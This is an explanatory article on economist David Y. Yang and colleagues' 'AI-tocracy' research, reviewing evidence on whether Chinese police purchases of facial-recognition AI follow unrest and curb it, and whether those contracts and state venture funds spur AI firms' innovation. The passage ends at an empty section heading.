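# David Y. Yang on AI-tocracy: how autocracies and AI reinforce each other

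## Who is David Y. Yang, and what does his work on AI and autocracy ask?

David Y. Yang is a Harvard economist who studies why authoritarian regimes last and what makes them change, mainly in China. With fellow economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, Wenwei Peng and Noam Yuchtman, he has asked whether artificial intelligence strengthens autocrats, and whether autocrats' demand for surveillance in turn drives AI innovation. They use "AI-tocracy" for a stable situation in which both happen. Their evidence is mostly from 2008 to 2021 and concerns facial-recognition AI, software that detects faces in images or video and matches them to people. It does not cover language models or AI in general.

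The argument rests on four studies, which cover local unrest in China, government data, state venture capital and exports of surveillance technology. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman worked on all four, joined by Kao on unrest and exports and by Peng on venture capital.

Yang grew up in China. He told The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* in September 2023 that this was a large part of what drew him to political economy, and that he was unaware of the censorship and propaganda while growing up. He studied statistics and business administration at Berkeley and earned a doctorate in economics at Stanford. He then held a fellowship at MIT before becoming an assistant professor at Harvard. He now holds the Yvonne P. L. Lui chair in economics and directs Harvard's Center for History and Economics, according to the Salata Institute's university profile, *David Yang*.

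His earlier work dealt with older instruments of control. Yang (2024) summarizes two of these studies in *China*, a survey of the country's political economy. With Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen, Yuchtman and Y. Jane Zhang, he found that a new high-school curriculum moved students' stated views toward the government's, and that the shift persisted years later. With Chen, he found that a leaky internet firewall works partly because people who have never seen censored news place little value on it and do not look for it. He also studied protest in Hong Kong with Cantoni, Yuchtman and Zhang. His research on protest includes the idea that people who take part once are more likely to do so again. This matters for the AI studies because it gives officials a reason to prepare for more unrest after a single episode.

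Yang's newest papers are mostly about subjects other than AI. EconPapers' *Details about David Y. Yang* lists *Laboratories of Autocracy* (2025), on relations between China's central and local governments, *International Power* (2025) and *A Network Approach to Geopolitics* (2026). The AI study on exports has not yet been published, but the American Economic Review has invited the team to resubmit it, according to Kao, a doctoral student at Harvard. The Fairbank Center's *David Yang* lists two co-written books on Chinese aerospace, from 2011 and 2014, and none on AI.

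Yang tends to be more careful in interviews than the coverage of his work. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) suggested that states like China may have a decisive edge in facial recognition. Yang told the magazine that people in the West debate the value of privacy but overlook how privacy rules hold back industries that need data, though he would not say whether the rules are justified. He suggested treating access to government data as public infrastructure, like roads, while keeping basic privacy protections. A year later he told The Harvard Crimson that he knew of no solid evidence that AI had damaged institutions in democracies such as the United States. He also doubted that Beijing has a coherent long-term plan to overtake America.

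He worried more about concentrated power, because rulers who hear less criticism make more mistakes. This complicates the idea of AI-tocracy, since a regime can become harder to dislodge while getting worse at noticing its own errors. Yang goes further in his 2024 survey, arguing that slowing growth may push China back toward open coercion, this time with better technology.

### The older view, and why AI might break it

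Yang told the Crimson that for about half a century, political economists thought autocracies could not be at the frontier of innovation, and took comfort from this. One reason is that a ruler who answers to no one can encourage a company to build something valuable and then tax it away or seize it. Nothing can hold him to a promise not to, so the company invests less than it would under a government that courts or voters could restrain. Economists call this a commitment problem. Rulers also have reason to be wary of innovation, since new technology and growth can erode the income and power they draw from the existing order.

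In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) point to historical exceptions such as aerospace in the Soviet Union and chemical engineering in imperial Germany. They argue that in such cases the regime appears to have gained political strength from the technology and backed its development with money and institutions.

Their argument about AI has the same structure. It requires that AI help the ruler keep control and that the ruler's purchases produce further innovation. Either condition could hold without the other. If facial recognition prevented unrest but police contracts tied up engineers who would otherwise write commercial software, the regime would benefit at the industry's expense. If the contracts made firms more inventive but didn't reduce unrest, they would amount to ordinary industrial policy. Beraja and colleagues conclude that both conditions hold for facial recognition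 in China.

AI might help a ruler keep control because it makes predictions, using the data it has to estimate what its user does not know, such as whose face a camera has caught. An autocrat can use these predictions to track individuals, guess who is likely to join a protest, and aim rewards and punishments at particular people. Prediction may also be more useful to him than to an elected government. Yang counts ignorance, along with the commitment problem, among the basic weaknesses of autocracy. Governments learn what people want from elections, independent groups and a free press. A ruler who suppresses these loses that information, though surveillance can recover some of it without restoring the freedoms.

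The case for further innovation rests largely on data. Facial-recognition software generally improves with the number of faces it trains on, and a state that watches its citizens closely has a great many. Economists call data nonrival because using it does not use it up. Images that train a police system can also help train a commercial one, as can the algorithm itself. Yang gave Harvard Magazine the example of a shop that wants to tell new visitors from returning customers, a problem much like a police department's. Contracts also bring in money that can cover the fixed costs of developing a product.

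Beraja and colleagues name several ways the spillover could fail. The firms that win sensitive police work may be good only at police work. Serving the government may draw staff away from commercial products. The winners may also take customers and engineers from their rivals, in which case the industry as a whole gains little.

The remaining concern is the fear of expropriation. A regime that relies on an industry for its survival has a reason not to plunder it, and the firms can see this. Yang's prime example is facial recognition, and he adds that many other sectors have no such assurance. Even the most successful entrepreneurs are at risk. Beraja and colleagues cite Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, who angered the Communist Party.

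Beraja and colleagues argue that AI contributes to China's political stability and that repression contributes to its AI industry, but they do not claim that either is the main cause. They also do not think the cycle is inevitable, because the ways autocracy usually hinders innovation could outweigh it. Democracies have their own versions, and the paper gives the example of DARPA, the American military research agency whose work led to the internet.

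### The Chinese records

Chinese government procurement records make it possible to test the argument. Yang told The Harvard Crimson that the state's procurement database is often far more comprehensive than those of developed countries, and that many of the contracts in it may reveal things the government is not proud of. Several of the studies use these records. Beraja and colleagues, who describe them in detail, extracted 2,997,105 contracts that all levels of government issued between 2013 and 2019. Each entry gives the good or service, the date, the value and the winning bid.

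To find the AI purchases, the team used the business database Tianyancha to list 7,837 Chinese firms that produce facial-recognition AI, and checked its categories by hand. The list includes specialists such as Yitu, hardware companies such as Hikvision that also develop AI software, and a few AI units inside conglomerates such as Baidu. The team matched the list against the contracts and found 28,023 in which police, domestic security or similar monitoring bodies bought from these firms, which it classed as public security contracts. Only 1,095 of the firms, or 14 percent, received any, averaging about 26 each.

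For example, a municipal police department in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang signed a contract on August 29, 2018, to expand its system for collecting identity information. The supplier had to provide facial recognition covering at least 30 million people.

The label "public security" is fairly loose. It covers flagship surveillance programs and police departments, but also "smart city" and digital urban management offices, whose work need not be political. Contracts also count as AI largely because of who sold them, so some purchases from a hardware company may contain less AI than the label implies. The baseline analysis excludes contracts with the central and provincial governments because it matches local buyers to local events. This exclusion matters most in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority, where the provincial government issued almost 40 percent of the public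 security AI contracts.

The data on unrest come from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. Beraja and colleagues found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 and assigned them to prefectures, the administrative level below the province. They count protests, demands (for aid or a change of policy, for example) and threats (to boycott, for example). Only about a quarter of the events are protests, so "unrest" in these studies often means something milder than a street protest. A few places and periods account for a large share of the events.

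Censorship could distort any count of unrest based on Chinese news. The authors reply that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that counts from other sources, including Radio Free Asia, show very similar levels. This is decent evidence on the overall level, but it is weaker for places that all reporters find hard to reach, since every source would miss the same events.

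The team measures innovation by counting software releases, meaning new products and major upgrades, which Chinese firms must register with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. To check the data's coverage, the team compared it with the stock-market prospectus of one large facial-recognition company, Megvii, and found all 103 releases listed there. Firms with more releases also tend to have a higher market value, which suggests that the count captures something of economic worth. But the team describes these products as generally small inventions that do not shift the technological frontier very far.

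It also matters whom the software is for. A new tool for the police shows that a firm is doing what the state paid for, while a new tool for retailers suggests that the benefit has spread. The team labeled 13,000 products by hand to train and check a neural network that sorted the products from their descriptions. The network's median accuracy was 98 percent for function, such as whether a product involved AI, but 72 percent for intended customer (government, commercial or general use), so more than a quarter of the products may have the wrong customer label.

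This probably matters less than the figure suggests, because the network identifies government software very accurately and tends to put doubtful commercial products into the general category. The commercial count is therefore more likely too low than too high. Even so, a result about total releases is more reliable than one that depends on the split between customers.

### Telling cause from coincidence

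Police forces do not buy surveillance at random. A prefecture with a lot of unrest may also have a fast-growing economy and many technology firms, and a firm that wins a contract may already have been growing. The studies use three standard methods to address these problems.

An event study lines firms up by the date of their first contract and compares their output before and after it. If the winners' output was already growing faster than other firms' before the contract, the contract is a poor explanation for their later success.

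An instrumental variable is an outside factor that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Here, the instrument is the weather. If thunderstorms change the chance of unrest and affect police purchases in no other way, then purchases that follow weather-driven unrest are a response to the unrest. The data can never fully prove that thunderstorms affect purchases only through unrest.

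A triple-differences analysis subtracts the before-and-after change among firms without contracts from the change among firms with them, then compares the result across types of contract, such as those from police departments and those from public hospitals. Benefits that come with any government contract, such as steady revenue or official connections, cancel out if both types provide them equally.

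## Does facial recognition help the Chinese state contain unrest?

Beraja and colleagues test whether police buy more facial recognition after unrest, and then whether places that have bought more of it see less unrest later. The evidence that unrest prompts purchases is much firmer than the evidence that the purchases reduce unrest.

### Police buy after unrest

In the Chinese data, unrest in one quarter predicts unrest in the next, which gives the police a reason to prepare. Issuing a contract takes time, so the team compared unrest in each quarter with AI purchases in the following one. They compared each prefecture with itself over time, removed changes common to the whole country, and controlled for local GDP, population, government revenue and earlier AI purchases.

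When unrest rises by one standard deviation, public security AI purchases rise by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate changes little with different controls. If purchases are a simple count of contracts, as in the team's results table, about 18 more events lead to roughly 0.7 more contracts. The average prefecture has only 2.4 events and 1.7 contracts a quarter, so 18 more events is a very large increase. A single extra event would correspond to about 0.04 of a contract.

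The timing supports the idea that unrest prompts purchases of facial recognition. Purchases are only slightly higher before an episode of unrest, jump in the quarter after it and then fade. If the link arose only because fast-growing prefectures had more unrest and more technology, purchases should have been high beforehand too.

Police also buy more high-resolution cameras after unrest, by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. A year after a police department buys AI, it hires fewer officers, and a larger share of its new hires work at desks instead of on patrol. Beraja and colleagues see this as a sign that departments use the software rather than buying it just for show. A tight budget could also explain the drop in hiring, but not obviously the shift to desk work. *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), a Portuguese translation of a *Journal of Democracy* article,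 describes a later stage of this shift, in which officers increasingly sit in command centers watching data that AI has filtered, and language models are taking over some of the coordination.

### What thunderstorms add

Something else, such as a factory closure, could still drive both unrest and purchases, so the team used the weather as an instrument for unrest. Officials may respond to unrest even when a change in the weather triggered it, because they cannot tell what caused it or fear that it will recur.

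The team started with 18 weather variables, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, and selected among them using LASSO, a statistical procedure that discards weak predictors. Which weather matters is hard to know in advance, because a storm may cause hardship and anger at the government's response, but it may also keep protesters at home or slow the police down. Researchers who choose the variables by hand can easily end up with a combination that produces a result by chance.

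They let the weather variables interact with one another and with an indicator of whether unrest had broken out in at least one other prefecture that day. The indicator matters because weather makes no difference to a protest that nobody was planning, but it may affect whether people protest locally on a day when others are protesting elsewhere. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. They then added up the daily predictions for each quarter.

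With this instrument, the estimated effect of unrest on AI purchases rises from 0.20 to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the larger estimate depends on how the data are split, because the procedure divides them at random, chooses predictors on one part and applies them to another. The reported 0.377 comes from one split, and the median across 100 splits was 0.241. This is still positive and close to the original 0.20, so the conclusion holds, but there is little reason to believe that the simple comparison misses half the effect. A version that uses only rain, thunder and wind also gives a positive result.

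Weather on its own does not predict purchases, and it predicts unrest only weakly. Beraja and colleagues find the lack of a link to purchases reassuring. If storms changed police spending directly, for example by damaging equipment, the weather should predict purchases even when nobody is protesting elsewhere. The weak link to unrest is more of a concern, because the instrument then depends on unrest in other places, which is not random as the weather is. A regional wave of protest could reach several neighboring prefectures that have similar weather and similar reasons to buy surveillance. The controls remove factors common to the whole country, but not those specific to a region.

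Economists and political scientists have also become warier of weather instruments. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Mellon (2025) reviewed 289 studies and compiled 194 possible ways for weather to affect an outcome other than through the cause under study. Mellon found that plausible effects of this kind are often large enough to overturn published results. *Spurious Weather Effects* shows that, because nearby places have similar rainfall, standard tests can find an effect where none exists if those places also have similar trends in the outcome. This happened in up to 99 percent of simulated cases. The China study's standard errors allow for correlation within a prefecture but not between neighboring prefectures. However, its estimate hardly changes when the team controls for local income and government revenue, two obvious routes by which weather could affect police purchases.

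### Do the purchases work?

Simply comparing places with more and less AI would mislead, because troubled places buy more of it. Facial recognition might then appear to cause unrest. The team asked instead whether the same weather leads to less unrest in a prefecture that already has more AI. Their equation is:

Unrestᵢₜ = β₁AIᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂Weatherᵢₜ + β₃(Weatherᵢₜ × AIᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here *i* is the prefecture and *t* the quarter. AI is the prefecture's stock of public security AI by the previous quarter, and Weather is the amount of unrest the weather model predicts. α and γ remove nationwide swings and lasting differences between prefectures, δX allows for local economic conditions, and ε is whatever remains. The coefficient of interest is β₃, which is negative if weather that favors unrest has less effect where the police have more AI.

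In the baseline estimate, a one standard deviation increase in such weather raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of AI. Where the stock is one standard deviation above average, the effect is smaller by 0.227, or about a quarter, at 0.691. With all the controls, the reduction is 28 percent. The table gives the baseline results and those for three other characteristics of a prefecture, all in standard deviations.

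| Characteristic of the prefecture | Effect of weather at the average | Change for each standard deviation more | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public security AI | 0.918 | −0.227 | 0.115 |
| Public security AI combined with cameras | 0.911 | −0.569 | 0.228 |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.938 | −0.044 | 0.030 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.977 | −0.011 | 0.019 |

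AI and cameras together reduce unrest the most. The team describes the reduction as a half, but the figures in the table work out to 62 percent. Cameras alone do not reduce unrest. This makes sense if people are deterred by the chance that the police will learn their names, since a camera can record a crowd without identifying anyone in it.

These results measure how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not how much unrest there is. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI is associated with only about 0.15 fewer events a quarter, and with all the controls the difference is indistinguishable from zero. Prefectures with more AI and cameras together have more unrest in average weather. Places with more unrest may buy more equipment, which could easily produce this pattern and hide a real reduction. The study shows that AI reduces the spikes in unrest that the weather model predicts,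 but it does not establish that AI reduces total unrest.

Some of the coverage does not make this distinction. Laursen (2023), in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, reported that buying more of the technology predicts less future unrest. But MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* noted that the team could not estimate the effect directly. Beraja told MIT News that the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest."

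### Other explanations

The baseline result is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from practically no reduction to a reduction of about half. It is significant at the 10 percent level and just misses the 5 percent level, though it is significant at 5 percent when the team controls for population or includes all the controls. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

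The larger difficulty is that AI was not assigned to prefectures at random. Those that buy a lot of it may have better governments that would have prevented unrest anyway. If so, AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools should also appear to prevent unrest, but its estimated effect is about a fifth as large and not statistically significant. Prefectures with more past unrest do not react differently to the weather. Local leaders' chances of promotion made no noticeable difference, and accounting for police hiring left the AI result almost unchanged.

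These checks are sensible but leave gaps. The estimate for non-security AI has the same sign as the main estimate, and the main tables do not test whether the two differ. The economic controls allow for richer or larger prefectures having more unrest in a given quarter, but not for weather affecting their unrest differently. Thunder might have less effect on unrest in a big city because there are more police or more places to shelter, and big cities may also buy more AI. Letting the effect of weather vary with wealth and population would test this directly.

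Another concern is the unrest data, which comes from news reports. *Study*, an article by Thea Singer for Northeastern University, describes research by David Lazer and colleagues on GDELT and similar databases. They found that only 21 percent of the protests GDELT reported were real, though that figure is not specific to China. Some of the errors occur because software misreads words, for instance when a politician "protests" a rival's remark.

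In *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy*, Göbel and Steinhardt (2022) used social media, dissident websites and the news to identify 3,107 protests in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Chongqing between 2014 and 2016. Of these, 93 percent appeared on social media, 3.1 percent in international news and 1.3 percent in domestic news. The domestic news reported none of the protests that challenged the regime. Social media also did better than the news when the researchers checked each source against rainfall and public holidays, which should both reduce protest, so news reports may be a weak measure for a study that links them to the weather.

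Random errors would mostly make the results noisier. It would be worse if officials who buy facial recognition also become better at keeping protests out of the news, because unrest would then seem to fall when only the reporting of it had fallen. Beraja and colleagues reply that their results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. This is some evidence against the problem, but because the news covers so few protests, a small change in reporting could still look like a large change in unrest.

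No independent team appears to have published a replication, although the paper's data are public. The closest test is *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study on the program of an August 2026 conference. It uses 136,330 protests, about fifteen times as many as in the GDELT data, and cameras located in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest, while camera density alone had no reliable citywide effect. The cities chose what to buy, so these associations may not be causal. But it is encouraging that the same pattern, including the unexpected result for cameras alone, appears in a much larger set of protests.

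### Cameras, police and neighborhood workers

The conference study also helps explain why cameras alone have so little effect. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 meters, but some of that protest seems to have moved a few hundred meters away.

Cameras may still help the regime contain unrest without identifying protesters, if people credit the government with safer streets. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell significantly faster between 2014 and 2019 in cities with denser camera networks. They used the earlier presence of local camera manufacturers to isolate the effect of the cameras. In a working-paper version, Feng, Ma and colleagues also linked surveillance to people feeling safer and being more satisfied with the government. But the effect of surveillance on behavior may not last. Chen and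 Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found that new surveillance made Chinese citizens more compliant at first, but that this faded as they got used to it.

The political scientist Minxin Pei emphasizes people more than equipment. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) presents his argument that China's system is formidable because it combines technology with the Communist Party's Leninist organization, which reaches deep into society. Another government cannot get the same results by buying the hardware. Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes the neighborhood agents who do much of the system's work. They visit people whom the authorities consider a threat to stability, record who moves in and out, and settle complaints before they grow into collective action. Agents who fail at these tasks can lose points and pay.

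Technology may matter partly because it makes neighborhood workers do their jobs. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang, who studied 51,611 government contracts. Some Chinese cities track neighborhood workers by smartphone and make them upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that adopted such monitoring had fewer protests. This suggests another explanation for the AI-tocracy result, since a prefecture that buys facial recognition may also start supervising its own staff more closely. Beraja and colleagues allowed for police hiring, but that would not capture closer supervision of neighborhood workers.

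The state also still uses physical force. When protests broke out in Jiangyou in August 2025, the authorities quickly sent in riot police, according to CSIS's *Bullying Triggers Protests and Crackdown in China*. This fits the AI-tocracy team's caution that China does not, or not "yet," owe its stability mainly to AI, though one case cannot show that surveillance fails in general.

### Can AI mislead an autocrat?

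Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI could leave autocrats worse informed. Farrell restates the case in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023). Machine learning can reinforce its own biases, and an authoritarian regime has fewer critics to notice and correct them. Farrell concedes that these were "plausibility claims," but points to research by Eddie Yang (not David Yang) that makes a similar argument with evidence. According to a summary that a reader quoted on Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, Eddie Yang found that China's AI surveillance predicts political trouble poorly without data from other sources, because citizens censor themselves and the training data therefore lack the information the regime wants.

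*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a further problem, which better data would not solve. Real threats to a regime are rare, so even an accurate system mostly flags innocent people. If ten people in a million are real threats and the system is right 99 percent of the time, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 others. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is then a threat. The police can investigate everyone flagged, which wastes effort and angers the innocent, or raise the bar for suspicion and miss some real threats.

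This objection weakens the AI-tocracy result less than it may seem to. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known individuals in controlled settings. Much of what the police want from facial recognition is this sort of identification, such as matching a face at a protest to an identity record. Picking out future troublemakers from the whole population is much harder. Some officials are interested in prediction too. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) reports that police in Fujian province have patented a system to detect "potential mass incidents" early from acoustic sensors, cameras and official reports. The objection about rare events would apply fully to that system.

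Surveillance can also create grievances. During the pandemic, China gave people color-coded health statuses that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that resentment of such controls helped fuel the "White Paper" protests that November, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. A system designed to identify individuals worked poorly against crowds that shared the same frustration. The AI-tocracy study's unrest data end in 2020, and its method compares how prefectures react to local weather, so it provides little evidence on whether facial recognition can contain a protest that spreads across the country.

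## Does the surveillance state make Chinese AI firms more innovative?

For AI-tocracy to sustain itself, police purchases of facial recognition must also lead to further innovation. The state could help firms by buying their software, giving them access to data or investing in them. There is good evidence that firms release more commercial software after winning police contracts, and reasonable evidence that data is part of the reason. The evidence on state investment is much weaker, and many of the firms it covers may have nothing to do with surveillance.

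### Police contracts and new products

Beraja and colleagues compared what firms released before and after their first politically motivated contract. They counted a public security contract as politically motivated if it came from a prefecture that had above-median unrest in the previous quarter, so they inferred the motive from the timing. They used only first contracts because winning a second may depend on how well the first one went.

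Within two years of the contract, firms release about 10 more products, an increase of 48.6 percent, and about five of these are commercial. These firms were not growing unusually fast beforehand, and the result is similar when the team uses unrest predicted from the weather. This makes it less likely that local economic booms explain both the protests and the new software.

But the winners may have gained useful connections, or officials may have chosen firms they already thought promising. The team therefore compared them with firms whose first contract came from a public body outside the security services, also in a place with recent unrest. The table shows the number of additional products after two years, with standard errors in parentheses.

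| Estimate | All products | Commercial | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after a first politically motivated contract | 10.7 (3.7) | 5.1 (2.4) | 3.5 (1.5) |
| Extra effect compared with non-security contracts | 9.8 (3.4) | 5.5 (2.2) | 2.2 (1.3) |
| Extra effect, controlling for firm size and contract value | 4.0 (3.8) | 2.0 (1.6) | −0.1 (1.5) |
| Extra effect, with the same controls and weather-predicted unrest | 4.1 (1.7) | 1.6 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.9) |

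Controlling for firm size and contract value cuts the extra effect by more than half, and it is no longer statistically significant. The team argues against controlling for contract value, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. That is fair if the question is whether police demand leads to innovation, but the drop also suggests that police contracts may help more partly because they are larger or go to larger firms. The weather-based estimate is about the same size and is significant, so police work probably has some extra effect, though it could easily be four products rather than ten.

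The team also compared police contracts that followed unrest with those from calmer places. Firms' commercial output rose at least as much after the contracts that followed unrest, so politically sensitive work does not seem to distract firms from other customers. The benefit is not specific to repression, since ordinary police contracts appear to help too. Unrest matters mainly because it leads the police to buy more.

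The results hold when the team counts only first versions and major upgrades, but this is weak evidence of quality because most of the products are small advances. Exports are a partial check on quality, since foreign buyers can choose other suppliers. Firms with a politically motivated first contract were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with a non-security first contract, which the team describes as a tripling.

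However, only 1 percent of the firms that won politically motivated contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so the result depends on very few companies. The overall rate of 1 percent is also hard to reconcile with an estimated increase of more than three percentage points from the contracts. The regression gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, which may explain the gap. The team found the export deals largely through press releases and news reports, and could have missed less publicized ones.

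To see whether the winners' gains came at their rivals' expense, the team studied firms that never won a contract. Those based in the same prefecture as a winner released almost exactly as much software as before. Winners' sister companies released about 1.4 more commercial products, but their total output did not change significantly.

Firms based in places with unrest released 24 more products, more than double the effect on the winners themselves. A spillover that large is hard to believe, and these places may have been growing for other reasons. None of the tests found significant harm, but they mostly covered firms in the same city or corporate group as a winner, so they would miss a rival elsewhere that lost its best engineers to one.

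### Shared data

A police contract can also give a firm data it can reuse in its commercial products. Training an algorithm to follow a face from one camera to the next takes a huge number of images from different angles. Street cameras supply these images, which private companies struggle to collect. Even if the firm cannot keep the images, it may be able to keep what the algorithm learned from them.

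Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, set out when this would increase commercial innovation. In their model, a firm's commercial output, q_c, depends on government data (d_g), private data (d_p), other inputs that all its products can share (s), and staff and equipment that only its commercial products use (n_c). For otherwise identical firms and contracts, the effect of more government data is:

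Δq_c/Δd_g = ∂F_c/∂d_g + (∂F_c/∂d_p)(Δd_p/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂s)(Δs/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂n_c)(Δn_c/Δd_g)

F_c is the function that turns these inputs into commercial software. The first term is the direct benefit of the data. The second is usually negative, because the firm may use less private data once it has the government's. The third is positive if handling so much data teaches the firm skills it can use elsewhere. The last is negative if work for the police takes engineers away from commercial products. If this last effect is large enough, commercial output falls.

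To see which effects are stronger, the team compared data-rich police contracts with data-scarce ones. A contract is data-rich if the prefecture had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person when it awarded the contract. The team counted cameras per person because a dense network records the same faces repeatedly, which gives better training data.

Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2 percent over their level before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9 percent. Since both rose, the contracts seem to help firms more than diverting staff hurts them.

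But firms also released about 5.8 more commercial products in the three years after a data-scarce contract. The difference in cameras therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the increase that follows a data-rich contract. The rest could come from money, experience, or the data that even a lightly monitored prefecture has.

The team also assumes that firms receive the data, since it could not observe any transfer. Places with many cameras may differ in other ways, such as being richer or giving firms different tasks. The result holds when the team controls for local income and for the contract's value and wording, and when it excludes Beijing and Shanghai. The effect of later contracts is harder to rule out, because the estimate includes everything that follows from the first one. If police forces with more cameras also buy more software later, some of the apparent effect of data could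 come from those sales.

Some of the firms' behavior suggests that they value the data. More of them bid for data-rich contracts, and they bid lower, as one would expect if access to data were part of the compensation. The winners also later release more software for storing and managing data. But the industry as a whole may benefit less than these firms do, because giving data to selected companies could discourage others from entering the market.

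Faster innovation may also leave citizens worse off. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021), in the working-paper version of *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, modeled this trade-off. In their model, surveillance produces data, firms use the data to develop commercial software, and the economy grows faster. But this takes resources away from consumption, and people dislike the state collecting and sharing their data. A representative citizen's welfare is:

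U = [1 / (ρ − (1 − θ)η)] × (C/Y − φD/Y)^(1−θ) / (1 − θ)

Here η is the growth rate, C/Y is consumption as a share of output, D/Y is government data relative to output, and φ is how much people dislike having that data collected. ρ is how heavily they discount the future, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. More data raises η, but it also increases the harm to privacy, φD/Y.

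In the team's numerical example, the best policy is to give firms some government data if people have no privacy concerns (φ = 0), but none if those concerns rise to φ = 0.1. Even without privacy concerns, raising the state's spending on surveillance software from about a tenth of the economy to a third increases growth but reduces welfare by about 40 percent, because people have less to consume. The example is useful for showing that growth is a poor measure of whether the policy is good. It is not useful for setting policy, because the team calls the numbers speculative and a third of the economy is an extreme amount to spend on surveillance.

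The model also leaves out the possibility that surveillance hinders innovation. Klarl (2023), in *Authoritarian Surveillance, Innovation and Growth*, models an autocracy in which surveillance supplies useful data but makes researchers less creative and productive.

### State investment

China's central and local governments also invest in young companies through venture capital funds. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces these investments through up to four layers of intermediate funds. By mid-2023, 1,863 government funds had total capital of $912 billion across all sectors. The funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

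*Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by the Stanford research center SCCEI, wrongly spreads the AI money across 1.4 million firms. That is the number of Chinese companies with AI-related terms in their registration, and the vast majority received nothing from the government funds. Announced totals can also be misleading. Wei reports in *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* that government guidance funds had a combined target of $1.52 trillion by 2021 but raised far less.

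The team defines AI broadly here, including firms that list "robotics" or "big data" among their activities. The study therefore covers much more than facial recognition, and it examines state investment in general, not surveillance. AI makes up about the same share of government funds' investments (23 percent) as of private funds' (21 percent), so the state has not focused unusually on it.

Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly and are relatively common in poorer ones. Government funds also choose AI firms with weaker track records. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had released about three times as much software as government-backed firms. The government-backed firms then increased their output by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, growing faster than the privately backed firms.

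This does not prove that government funds are better investors, or that their money caused the growth. High percentage growth is easier from a low base. A firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400 percent but adds more than twice as many products. The privately backed firms still had more software in total at the end. Some of the government-backed firms may also have had longer to grow, or might have done well without the money. Beraja and colleagues find that funds do better with firms from their own city, which suggests that they know things about local companies that are not in the data. That makes it harder to separate good selection from the effect of the investment.

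Private investors often follow the state. Of the 4,115 AI firms with both government and private funding, 71 percent received government money first. Private funds were more likely to invest after a government fund had chosen the firm directly than after government money had reached it through another fund, especially if the firm had a weak track record. The team thinks private investors treat the government's choice as a sign that the firm is promising or fits government plans. Investors may also expect a state-backed firm to receive favors, and the team acknowledges that connections and corruption could play a part.

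Newer research supports the idea that government funds attract other money. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, studied a 2014 budget reform that made it harder for cities to pay subsidies. Cities that had relied more on subsidies turned more to government funds, and private venture investment there rose too. Fewer new firms appeared, but they had more capital, and patents increased. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the order in which investors arrived. But the reform reduced subsidies while encouraging government funds, so the results show the effect of replacing subsidies with funds. *Government Venture Capital* (2026) also links government investment to more borrowing and real investment by the firms that receive it, using data from a large Chinese bank.

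Zhang (2025) is less positive about the drop in new firms. Using 20 years of data from 280 Chinese cities, Zhang found that government funds increase early-stage investment but appear to discourage entrepreneurship overall, because large amounts of money go to the industries the government favors. Cheng and colleagues see the same drop as a sign that weaker firms are staying away. The rise in patents supports their view, but we cannot tell from patents what the firms that stayed away would have done.

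Many fund managers would also rather not take the state's money. According to SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, the average manager would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid it, and the best-performing private firms dislike it most. So private investors may be happy to back a company the state has chosen but not want the state as a partner in their own fund.

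None of this research settles whether the funds are worth their cost, or whether other policies would produce more innovation for the same money. Beraja and colleagues say both questions need more evidence.

### Beyond facial recognition

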